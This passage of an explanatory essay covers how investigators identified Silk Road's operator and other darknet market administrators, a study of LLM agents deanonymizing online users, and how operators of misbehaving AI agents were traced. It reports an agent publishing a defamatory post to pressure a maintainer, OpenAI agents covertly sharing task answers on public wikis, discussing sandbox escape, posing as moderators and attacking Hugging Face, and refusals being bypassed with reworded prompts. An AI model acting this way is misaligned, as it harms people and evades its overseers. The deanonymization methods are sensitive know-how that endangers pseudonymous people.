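Prosecutors proved who had run Silk Road from 2011 onwards mostly with records Ulbricht had kept. Lynch lists thousands of pages of chats with employees, journal entries about owning the site, a to-do list, a copy of the site's database, and spreadsheets of its servers, costs and profits. One file contained the instructions Dread Pirate Roberts had given the original Cirrus for reaching the staff chat. In the journal, Ulbricht described growing hallucinogenic mushrooms in 2010 to sell cheaply and attract the first customers. A year later he wrote that he looked forward to somebody telling him about Silk Road without knowing that "I was its creator".

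Dread Pirate Roberts's public PGP key never changed, so the private key on the laptop had produced every valid signature under that name. This rules out a successor who made a new key, but not one who received a copy of the old key, because a key is a file that the seller of a website could hand over with everything else.

Agents seized about $18 million worth of bitcoins from Ulbricht's laptop and traced them through the blockchain. About 89% had come from Silk Road's servers in Iceland. Dratel had promised in his opening statement to show that Ulbricht's coins came from innocent speculation, but he presented no evidence of their source.

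Prosecutors also compared what Dread Pirate Roberts had written about his travels with evidence from Ulbricht's Facebook and Gmail accounts. In late January 2012, Dread Pirate Roberts told two people that he was in Thailand, and mentioned beaches and jungles. Ulbricht's Facebook page had an album called "Thailand, February 2012", with a photograph of him in front of what looked like a beach and jungle. Another match was weaker because it would fit many people. On October 30, 2011, Dread Pirate Roberts said he would be travelling soon, and an itinerary in Ulbricht's Gmail had him leaving on November 15.

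Some of the records concern murder for hire. In March 2013 a vendor threatened to publish the names and addresses of Silk Road's users, and Dread Pirate Roberts agreed to pay $150,000 in bitcoins to have him killed. He later paid $500,000 for four more killings. A file on the laptop read, "Got word that the blackmailer was executed." There is no evidence that anyone died, and the government's theory was that the supposed hitman had swindled Dread Pirate Roberts. The New York prosecutors didn't charge the plots as separate crimes, but they used them as evidence of how he ran the business. The payments were also evidence of his identity, because an expert connected those for all five killings to wallets on the laptop.

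Agents found crumpled handwritten notes in Ulbricht's bedroom bin about improving how the site rated vendors. Dread Pirate Roberts had just announced the same project on the forum.

### The claim that Ulbricht had sold the site

Dratel conceded in his opening statement that Ulbricht had created Silk Road. He argued that Ulbricht sold it in 2011 and that the buyer lured him back near the end to take the blame. At the end of the trial's first week, Dratel named Karpeles as the man who had "set up" his client, Courthouse News reported. This defence could explain both the early forum posts and the arrest. It also fit the pseudonym, which came from a story in which the captaincy changes hands.

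Testimony from a government witness supported the claim that Ulbricht had sold Silk Road. Richard Bates, a friend who had helped Ulbricht with the site's programming, said Ulbricht told him in November 2011 that he had sold it. Bates believed him. In February 2013, Ulbricht wrote to Bates that he was glad Silk Road was "not my problem anymore".

Prosecutors answered with a chat from the laptop, dated December 9, 2011. In it, Variety Jones asked whether anyone else knew of Ulbricht's involvement. Ulbricht replied that two people did, but "they think I sold the site and got out". He said he had told them this about a month earlier, which fits Bates's account. Variety Jones proposed the name Dread Pirate Roberts five weeks after the chat. According to Courthouse News, Turner told the jury that Dread Pirate Roberts later called the idea of a rotating command "my little alibi".

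Dratel replied that the chat logs were "phony". Anyone with access to Ulbricht's Gmail, he said, could have edited them and "sprinkled" in facts from his life, Courthouse News reported. This again raises the problem of counting related evidence twice, this time in the defendant's favour. Somebody able to plant a journal could plant a chat log too, so thousands of pages of journals and chats shouldn't be counted as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that the journal has a ratio of 10,000 and takes the odds from 4 to 1 to 40,000 to 1. Multiplying by another 10,000 for the chat log would give 400 million to 1. But if a framer would certainly have planted both, the log's ratio against the framing theory is 1, and the odds stay at 40,000 to 1.

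Access to his Gmail would also explain some of the travel matches, because a forger would have read the itineraries first.

The strongest evidence against the framing theory is the evidence a forger couldn't have made at a keyboard. He would have had to get into Ulbricht's bedroom to leave notes in Ulbricht's handwriting in the bin. He would also have had to leave $18 million on Ulbricht's laptop, most of it traceable through a public ledger to the Silk Road servers. To invent a conversation that fitted what Ulbricht told Bates in November 2011, he would have had to know what was said and when. Vice reported that Turner told the jury there were "no little elves" who had put the evidence on the laptop. The defence blamed the "real" Dread Pirate Roberts, but Lynch points out that it never explained how anybody could have planted so much material of so many kinds.

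The defence complained about limits on what it could show the jury. *Trial*, a page by the campaign for Ulbricht's release, objects that the judge, Katherine Forrest, first called Der-Yeghiayan's evidence about other suspects "highly relevant" and then forbade questions about his beliefs about Karpeles. She reasoned that an agent's past suspicions are not evidence, and the same rule would have stopped Der-Yeghiayan from telling jurors that he believed Ulbricht was guilty. She let Dratel go through the Athavale similarities one by one, as long as the agent didn't say what he had concluded from them.

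Forrest also barred two defence experts, on internet security and Bitcoin, because the defence had announced them late and hadn't summarised their opinions. Lynch calls this a harsh sanction but upholds it, noting that even on appeal the defence had not explained how the experts would have cast doubt on the laptop evidence.

One piece of evidence that the jury didn't hear came from Andrew Jones, a Silk Road administrator. Jones and Dread Pirate Roberts had agreed on a private question and answer so that they could recognise each other. When Jones asked the question in August or September 2013, Dread Pirate Roberts didn't know the answer, as you would expect of a new owner. But later in the same chat he correctly named Jones's first job on the site, which was running a book club. Lynch thinks the second answer cancels out the first. A successor with the old chat logs could have looked up the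 job, but he could probably have looked up the agreed answer too. It seems simpler to suppose that he was the same man and had forgotten the agreed answer.

None of this evidence rules out that someone else occasionally typed as Dread Pirate Roberts. Prosecutors didn't need to rule it out, because a person who owns a criminal business is still guilty of running it even if he sometimes lets a colleague use the account.

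### The corrupt agents

Like Force, Shaun Bridges stole while working on the investigation. Bridges, a Secret Service agent also assigned to Baltimore, got into the account of an administrator called Curtis Green in January 2013. According to the criminal complaint against the two agents, he changed users' passwords, emptied their Bitcoin wallets and kept $350,000. Dread Pirate Roberts blamed Green and offered a drug dealer called Nob $80,000 to kill him. Nob was Force working undercover, and he faked the murder. Force also kept bitcoins that Dread Pirate Roberts had paid him for inside information about the investigation. Both agents pleaded guilty to money laundering and obstruction of justice, and Force also pleaded guilty to extortion.

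The government told the defence about Force six weeks before the trial but didn't disclose Bridges's thefts until the trial was over. Forrest refused to unseal the government's letter about Force because a grand jury was still investigating him. She also refused to postpone the trial, reasoning that a delay wouldn't help the defence because nothing the government had revealed about Force's corruption tended to clear Ulbricht. The jury never learned that an agent on the case had been stealing from the site. Dratel (2016) argued in *Brief for Defendant-Appellant* that the Baltimore and New York investigations were "coordinated and combined", so corruption in one could have affected the other.

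This argument has some merit, because an agent who can reset passwords can act as other users. That weakens any Silk Road record that depends on who was logged in to an account Force or Bridges could reach. Prosecutors partly accepted this and withdrew evidence that Force had touched, including the plot against Green, which would otherwise have been among their most damaging material. But Lynch found no item shown to the jury that came from either agent. The defence also did not explain how stealing from accounts on the site would have let the agents put two years of journals on a laptop in San Francisco.

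Forrest rejected the request for a new trial in April 2015. She wrote that the evidence of guilt was "overwhelming" and "went unrebutted" (quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Responds To Ross Ulbricht's Request For A New Trial*, 2015). It went unrebutted partly because she had excluded the two experts who might have challenged it. However, the defence did not describe what they would have said in its appeal, though it could have.

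The jury took about three and a half hours to find Ulbricht guilty on all seven counts. In 2017 the appeals court upheld the conviction and his life sentence. President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

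## When accidental traces identify someone

The Gmail address that gave investigators Ulbricht's name was useful only because several other things were true:

- One person ran the site, and he had a past, including an email account in his own name and public profiles that anyone could look up.
- He kept his pseudonyms for a long time, so a fact about altoid from 2011 was still worth knowing in 2013.
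- Other people's computers stored old data where he couldn't reach it, such as the forum reply that quoted a vanished post.
- Companies like Stack Overflow answered subpoenas.
- Gary Alford persisted when his colleagues weren't interested.

One case isn't enough to tell which of these conditions an investigation needs. Two later drug markets are useful comparisons because personal email addresses also led investigators to the men accused of running them, though in different ways.

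### Silk Road 2.0 and AlphaBay

Silk Road 2.0 opened in November 2013, about five weeks after the original closed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator Of “Silk Road 2.0” Website Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, its first administrator also used the name Dread Pirate Roberts. Ulbricht was already under arrest, so this time someone else had taken over the name. Prosecutors alleged that Blake Benthall of San Francisco, using the name "Defcon", took control in late December. By September 2014 the site had about 150,000 active users and sales of at least $8 million a month.

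A Homeland Security agent had infiltrated the support staff and dealt directly with Defcon throughout his time in charge. That was good evidence of what Defcon did, but Defcon was still a pseudonym. The server's hosting company had a better clue to his identity in its records, which showed that the person controlling the server used the email address blake@benthall.net, according to the complaint quoted by Krebs on Security (2014).

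Nobody could have found this address with Google, because it was in a private company's customer records. Before investigators could know which company to ask for those records, they had to find a server that Tor was supposed to hide. Techdirt's *Guy Accused Of Operating Silk Road 2.0 Arrested In SF* (2014) noted that it wasn't clear how the FBI had done this, and the government hadn't explained it. Benthall had been Defcon for less than a year, but registering the server with his personal email address still made him traceable.

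Identifying who ran AlphaBay took longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment dates the site's creation to about July 2014 and accuses Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian who had lived in Bangkok, of running it as "Alpha02" and "Admin". Undercover investigators began buying from the site within a year of its opening. Over two years they bought heroin, fentanyl, a device for copying bank cards and 46 fake driving licences, according to The Daily Beast's *The mistake that brought down AlphaBay, the dark web's biggest market*, but they struggled to learn who ran it.

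In December 2016, investigators learned that two years earlier, AlphaBay's forum had been sending welcome emails that contained the personal Hotmail address of the site's founder, Alexandre Cazes. The address, Pimp_Alex_91@hotmail.com, was in the header, technical information that most email programs hide. VICE's *Alleged dark web kingpin doxed himself with his personal hotmail address* quotes the government's account, which says the address was also in the forum's password-recovery emails. Cazes could have removed the address from later emails, but he couldn't delete the ones already in other people's inboxes.

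Cazes had also reused his identifiers. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* describes how names, the Hotmail address and a company called EBX Technologies left a trail across AlphaBay and other websites. So the AlphaBay case meets most of the Silk Road conditions: Cazes had a personal history, he kept using the same names, and other people held old data about him.

The government's account of AlphaBay has been tested less than its account of Silk Road because Cazes never stood trial. Thai police arrested him on July 5, 2017, and he died in custody a week later, apparently by suicide, according to a case record by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts* warned that the public might never know whether prosecutors had used parallel construction to hide where their information came from. Even if the Hotmail address is real evidence, investigators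 may have first heard of Cazes some other way.

In all three cases, someone used a personal email address for the business of a secret market. Ulbricht and Cazes both did so in the first year, probably because a new market has few customers and its owner has little reason to expect a federal investigation. By the time the owner has good reason to be careful, the early messages are on other people's computers. This kind of trace is therefore most likely to catch people who became careful later, and much less likely to catch a careful actor, someone who plans from the start not to be identified and has the means to keep to the plan.

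### The operators nobody caught

The three cases are a biased sample. The public knows about these email addresses because investigators caught the men who used them, so the cases show how investigators catch people but not how often they succeed. They therefore give less support than they seem to for what George Venizelos, the FBI's New York head, said when the agency announced Benthall's arrest, that "those who hide behind the keyboard will ultimately be found".

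Suppose a hundred people run hidden markets, forty carelessly and sixty carefully. Police catch thirty of the careless operators and three of the careful ones. The other sixty-seven, including ten careless operators, get away. Anyone who studies only the thirty-three solved cases will find a careless mistake in thirty of them, and may wrongly conclude that criminals nearly always slip up.

In the mid-2010s Gwern Branwen, a researcher who had spent years collecting reports of dark web arrests, knew of around 70 markets and only four arrested operators, including Ulbricht and Benthall. "Operating a market looks pretty attractive at this point," Branwen told Motherboard in *This researcher is tallying arrests from dark web markets*. None of the available figures, including these, measures exactly how often accidental traces identify someone.

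Four in 70 is about 6%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of an operator's chance of arrest. Some arrests never become public, and Branwen called the database a lower limit, although he thought it probably included at least 90% of operators' arrests. The same people may have run several markets. Police may catch someone years later, and the count is too old to include Cazes.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) examined 31 markets that operated between 2011 and 2019, seven of which were still running. Police had raided nine of the 24 that closed. Operators had chosen to end the other fifteen, closing three voluntarily and ending twelve in exit scams, in which they disappear with their customers' money.

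An administrator who closes their own market may still be arrested. ElBahrawy and colleagues recount that the administrator of Sheep Marketplace vanished in 2013 with $100 million of users' money, but the four arrests Branwen lists include that of Tomáš Jiřikovský in connection with that market. Conversely, police who raid a server may not learn who ran it.

The best evidence that operators can avoid being caught is that some who ran large markets remained free for years. *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, reports that police had not yet caught the administrators of Agora, ASAP, White House Market and Evolution. *How darknet market users learned to worry more and love PGP* (2022) also lists Agora's closure as voluntary, with no arrests.

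After Evolution's founders, Verto and Kimble, ran off with their customers' money, thousands of amateurs followed the bitcoins and searched for clues, and some offered money for the names of other staff. According to Luckbox's *Darkest Markets*, they never located the founders. They were persistent and had a strong motive, but they couldn't subpoena a hosting company, so they would have had no way to see it if Verto had made Benthall's mistake.

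How long a market runs also affects whether its operator is identified. Darknet markets lasted an average of one year and four months between 2010 and 2023, according to UNODC's *Drug supply>>Dark Web*. Silk Road lasted twice that, and AlphaBay about three years. If AlphaBay had closed at the average age, it would have been gone for months when investigators learned of the Hotmail address. The old emails would still have existed, but fewer people would have had a reason to examine them.

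None of this gives a rate of identification, because police may know the name of someone they haven't arrested. The charges may be secret, or the person may live in a country that won't extradite them. The figures do show that many operators, including some of the most successful, have avoided any publicly known arrest. Nobody can prove Venizelos wrong, because his "ultimately" has no deadline, but a victim seeking compensation can't wait forever.

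### Searching with language models

Investigators have usually saved this sort of detective work for important targets because it takes so long. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a thesis on the Silk Road evidence as an example of the manual effort, and tests whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind modern chatbots, can do the work instead.

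Testing this on people who are really anonymous is difficult, because nobody can check the answers and a correct answer exposes someone. The researchers therefore started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. An LLM summarised what each user had written. The summaries were then stripped of names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that would lead straight to the person in a search, but kept broader details, such as a university, an approximate age or an interest in chess. The researchers gave each edited summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it to identify the person.

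The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. (These published figures add up to 337, not 338.) It correctly named 67% of all the people (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on three smaller groups:

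| Group | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Software engineers discussing careers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Scientists in interview transcripts | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

The scientists are the most realistic group because their anonymity was not simulated. The AI company Anthropic had removed identifying details from the interviews before publishing them, but the scientists had described their research, and the agent could match those descriptions to published papers. The results for this group are less certain, because the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each name was right.

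Nobody can tell how much of a web-searching agent's success comes from the search engine, so Lermen and colleagues also built a system with fixed steps that worked in the opposite direction. It started with a person's LinkedIn profile and looked for that person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An LLM summarised every account, and another program converted each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries had similar numbers. The system used these numbers to find the 100 accounts closest to the profile. An LLM chose the most likely match, and a stronger LLM checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The researchers could then discard answers below whatever score they set.

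With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the 987 people it searched for. Without the LLMs that chose and checked a candidate, it found 4.4%. An older statistical method, adapted from a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

Another experiment used posts by Reddit users who discussed films. The researchers split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, one with posts from a general film forum and one with posts from more specialised forums. They reduced the posts to film titles, ratings and dates, and had the system match the halves among 9,781 candidates. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

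Ordinary remarks can also leave an accidental trace. Ulbricht typed his email address where he shouldn't have, which he could easily have avoided. The film fans made no such mistake, but the combination of ordinary things they said about films was distinctive. Someone who writes under a pseudonym for years will find it much harder to keep their opinions out of their writing than their email address.

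Many traces can't be found with a web search, though. Of the email addresses that identified the three market operators, only Ulbricht's was on a public page. Benthall's was in a company's records and Cazes's was in private emails, so finding them required help from somebody who had the data.

Faster searching might not have helped much even with Ulbricht. An agent could have saved Alford about a week of reading, but the long delay came after he had the name. If the agent had also given his supervisors many other names, one in ten of them wrong, they might have been even less inclined to listen.

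### How many wrong names

At the rates in the Hacker News test, a search of 10,000 accounts would produce about 6,700 right names and 740 wrong ones, belonging to people with no connection to the accounts. The search would cost between $10,000 and $40,000, and somebody would then have to check more than 7,000 names to find the wrong ones.

Even this is optimistic, because every person in the test had a public profile for the agent to find. On a real forum, many users won't. For those accounts, the best possible result is no name at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

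precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owners can be found. T is the share of those accounts that get the right name, and M is the share that get a wrong one. F is the share of the remaining accounts that get a name, which is always wrong.

In the Hacker News test, T was about 0.67 and M about 0.074. The researchers didn't measure F for the web-searching agent. If F is also 0.074 and only one account in ten has an owner who can be found, precision falls from 90% to about 47%. Out of 10,000 accounts, the agent would name about 670 people correctly and about 740 wrongly.

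In this example, the system makes as many wrong guesses about ordinary accounts as it did about the test accounts, but most of the right guesses are gone, so a larger share of its guesses are wrong. This holds even if the researchers are right that a well-calibrated system shouldn't make more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts than about their test accounts.

A stricter threshold can reduce false matches. In another Reddit experiment, the researchers estimated that a version of the fixed system could keep 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, by answering only when it was very confident. It would then find about 9% of the true matches, so someone investigating one particular pseudonym would usually get no answer.

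### What the test says about careful people

Every Hacker News user in the study had publicly linked the account to their real name. Removing the link afterwards didn't change their years of comments, which included the details about jobs, cities and colleagues that people mention when they don't mind being recognised. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts are probably easier to identify than average ones.

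A careful actor would be harder to identify than average, and the results for people who revealed less give some idea of how much harder. The agent named only a quarter of the software engineers, probably because many of them wrote about their careers without mentioning employers or projects. The film fans with a single film in common were rarely identified. Neither group was hiding, and both gave the system true information. The study didn't test people who invent a home town, write as little as possible and discard each account after a month.

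The models in the study date from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so an agent today could probably name more of the 338. It might also do better at identifying people who reveal very little, but even a better model can't find a connection that nobody has recorded. The 67% figure applies to people who talk freely under a pseudonym, so it would be a bad estimate of the chance of identifying the founders of Evolution.

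### Privacy and lawful use

Most of the people at greatest risk from these searches aren't criminals. Lermen and colleagues mention that activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers depend on pseudonyms, and they warn that governments could use the technique against dissidents and journalists. More precise software wouldn't solve this problem, because correctly identifying an abuse survivor puts them in danger.

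AI companies can't easily prevent this kind of deanonymization. The fixed system only summarises text, compares summaries and ranks candidates, and each of these tasks looks like ordinary use. Lermen reports in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that agents sometimes refused to help, but that small changes to the prompts avoided the refusals. Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

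There is still a reasonable case for letting investigators use the technique. Alford started with a serious crime and a pseudonym connected to it, and he read public posts. If a tax agent may do that by hand over a weekend, it's hard to see why software shouldn't do it in minutes. Scale makes the difference. An investigator who searches for the person behind one pseudonym gets at most a few names and can check them. Someone who searches an entire forum in case the results are useful later exposes thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything and links hundreds of others to accounts they have never used.

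A sensible rule would require investigators to have a specific offence before they search for a name and independent evidence after they find one. The name should count as a lead, which is how Alford's colleagues should have treated the one he found, but it shouldn't be enough for a warrant to search someone's home. If the case reaches court, the defence should learn that software proposed the name and whether it proposed anyone else first.

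Websites can also make mass searches harder. Lermen and colleagues recommend limiting how quickly anyone can collect user data, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk downloads. These measures would obstruct someone trying to identify everyone on a forum. They would hardly affect an investigator reading one account's posts, or a stalker, who is usually interested in only one person.

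## What AI agents have revealed about their operators

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. Shambaugh had rejected a change the agent proposed to the library's code. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long and got some facts wrong, the agent tried to shame him into accepting the change. The agent kept a blog, commented under its own username and did most of its work on a public website, but none of this evidence gave Shambaugh the operator's name.

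### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

The website was GitHub, where programmers share code. Anyone can download a time-stamped record of an account's public activity there. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, charted the agent's record using a method that Robert Lehmann had sent him. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour run.

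The chart is good evidence that software was doing the work, because nobody stays at a keyboard for 59 hours. It is weaker evidence that nobody was directing the software, because an operator could have sent one instruction and left it running. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which can suggest a person's time zone. But the agent spent much of its time replying to people, and he thought the plot mostly showed when US users were active.

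The agent's name did not help identify its operator either. A reader ran a reverse image search on its profile picture and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The agent's remarks about its origins were inconsistent. In one comment it said its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also said it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

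Shambaugh then asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they liked. He asked them to prove they controlled the agent by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key on one of its accounts. Dread Pirate Roberts had likewise used PGP signatures to prove control of the pseudonym.

Six days after the attack, someone came forward as the agent's operator in a statement on its blog. Shambaugh discussed the statement in a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces. The operator said they had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep it from leaking the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single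 company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they apologised to Shambaugh "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

The statement's style suggests that a human wrote it, although its location doesn't prove this because the agent could publish on that blog too. The statement rambles and has spelling mistakes, while the agent's posts have the tidy headings and lists typical of AI writing. It also has curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. The file that set the agent's personality has similar human mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!"

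Shambaugh's personal estimate was a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. He pointed out that the operator may have made up the whole account. His estimates add up to a 95% chance that an agent was involved, but they leave a lot of doubt about how much its operator was to blame.

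This case has two of the five links in a full attribution. An agent very probably wrote the post, and the agent used a known GitHub account. Nobody has publicly connected that account to a real person, so nobody can hold that person accountable for the post. The public could read the GitHub record, but not the operator's messages to the agent or the model providers' logs.

Using several providers hid the agent's overall behaviour from each company, but it may have given the operator less protection than it seems to. A company that charges for its model normally has some record of who is paying, and an investigator with subpoena power could request those records from several companies instead of one. Similar customer records led investigators to Blake Benthall. Shambaugh had no subpoena power, but he did ask GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

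He also found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. The public doesn't know how closely these accidental traces could identify the operator.

Bryan Jacobs, the operator of another agent, TomWikiAssist, spoke to reporters under his own name. The agent had complained publicly about its treatment after Wikipedia banned it. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs called the ban an overreaction, objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent, and admitted that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. That admission gives him some responsibility for what the agent wrote. MJ Rathbun's operator made a fuller statement but remains anonymous, so nobody can hold them to it.

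### The agents on the German wiki

DSE wiki is a German-language programming wiki, about 25 years old, that people had edited about 20 times in the past decade. Between May 24 and July 2, 2026, AI agents used it as a message board to share answers to tasks that someone had set them. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026) report finding about 18,000 posts by these agents, most on DSE wiki and the rest on other public sites.

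The site had so few human users that it was easy to tell them from the agents. Finding out who ran the agents was harder, and the researchers had to rely on four signs.

The names the agents chose were one clue to their operator. The agents signed with 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* concluded that the agents "were not hiding their affiliation".

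The network addresses were another sign. *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. It also reports page requests labelled "ChatGPT-User", the name OpenAI's browsing tool sends when it fetches a page.

The most interesting clue came from human visitors to the wiki, which publicly logs their addresses. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on June 21. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on June 22 and afterwards edited only on July 1 and 2. The wiki logged visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses on June 26. Von Arx and colleagues inferred that people at OpenAI had discovered the message board and shut the agents down.

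If so, OpenAI's staff made a very human slip. They went to look at the evidence and left more of it behind.

### OpenAI or one of its customers?

All these signs point towards OpenAI, but OpenAI also sells access to its models. Suppose an outside company had been running the agents on an OpenAI model. The public evidence might have looked much the same:

| Sign | If OpenAI ran the agents | If a customer ran them |
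|---|---|---|
| Names that refer to OpenAI | The agents named the company running them | The agents named the maker of their model |
| Edits from Azure | OpenAI sometimes uses Azure | So do many other companies |
| Requests labelled "ChatGPT-User" | Its agents or staff fetched pages with its own tool | Anyone using ChatGPT could have caused them |
| OpenAI visits, then a sudden stop | Staff found their own agents and stopped them | Staff found a customer's agents and suspended the account |
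| Thirty-three addresses on June 26 | Staff were looking at what their agents had done | Staff were looking at a strange case of misuse |

The names the agents used are the weakest evidence. Some agents posed as the wiki's moderators, which shows that they would sign with false names. An agent might also call itself "OpenAIResearcher" because the name sounds respectable. The label on a page request is just text that the sender supplies, and other software can copy it.

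The visits are much better evidence that OpenAI was involved somehow. Visits from 33 OpenAI addresses to a forgotten German wiki would be unlikely if the problem had nothing to do with the company. They don't show how it was involved, though, because a provider that discovered a customer's misuse would also look at the damage and cut off the customer. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped the agents, either. The wiki's administrator was deleting their pages that same week, and their tasks may simply have ended.

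The agents' tasks make it somewhat less likely that an outside customer was running them. The agents were answering timed series of questions, usually five, with long waits in between. That looks more like testing or training a model than work a business would pay for. But universities and evaluation companies also test models, and some of them are OpenAI's customers.

The researchers couldn't see the company records that could have settled the question, such as those showing who had rented the Azure machines and whose account the agents ran on. They acknowledged that they had only what the agents wrote on the wiki, and that the agents' reasoning was internal to OpenAI. Ars Technica calls their conclusion that the agents came from OpenAI an educated guess.

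OpenAI confirmed the guess that the agents were its own, but only after Reuters had reported the story. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In its statement, OpenAI called the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system hadn't followed human intentions, and compared it to incidents the company had already disclosed. The statement didn't mention what OpenAI had known or when.

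The confirmation ruled out an outside customer and connected the posts to the organisation behind them. That covers the first three of the five links, although the public still hasn't seen the internal account or test run that connects them. Getting this far would have been much harder if OpenAI had said nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that OpenAI's August 31 reply to a letter from Congress did not mention the wiki, even though one of the questions was rather clearly about such incidents.

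OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed receiving the report but wouldn't say when. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but no equivalent US law covered this incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly connected the wiki posts to a particular employee. A plaintiff may not need to identify one, because a company can be a defendant. In November 2026, California sued over the other incident of that summer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later.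 The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight.

These are allegations, and the court hasn't yet decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible. Access to records is also disputed. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. So the last two links are still in dispute, even though everyone agrees whose agents they were.

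### The sites that nobody has traced

After the researchers published their data, other people could search for more message boards. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how he and other volunteers, calling themselves Swarmchasers, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

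Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts, which AI agents had probably written, but for most of the sites they couldn't tell which company was running the agents. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

Some of the finds were supported by more evidence. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) describes more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, in which agents worked together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Researchers attributed these messages to the same group of agents as the wiki posts, which is reasonable if the tasks and phrases match. A match would be weaker evidence now, because anyone can read the published posts and make an agent write like them.

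An agent's traces can also point to the wrong person. Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had taken data from an FBI crime-statistics site using access keys that other people had carelessly left in public. An access key is a code that connects a request to a registered user. At least one of these keys ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University. An investigator who started with the key would have found its owner, who had nothing to do with the agents. Karen, whose computer was hijacked in Lin's scenario, was in the same position.

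The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did its own investigation. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests, and attributed them all to OpenAI's agents. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) gives a more cautious attribution, quoting the foundation as saying it "believe[s]" OpenAI ran the agents. OpenAI didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.

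The foundation runs one of the world's largest websites and has more data about its visitors than a volunteer does, so its belief is some evidence. But without a reply from OpenAI, it is unconfirmed. The foundation also complained about how much effort the investigation had taken, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

### Criminal operators

OpenAI could be asked for a comment. Criminals can't, so investigators depend on what they find in the tools and on the servers.

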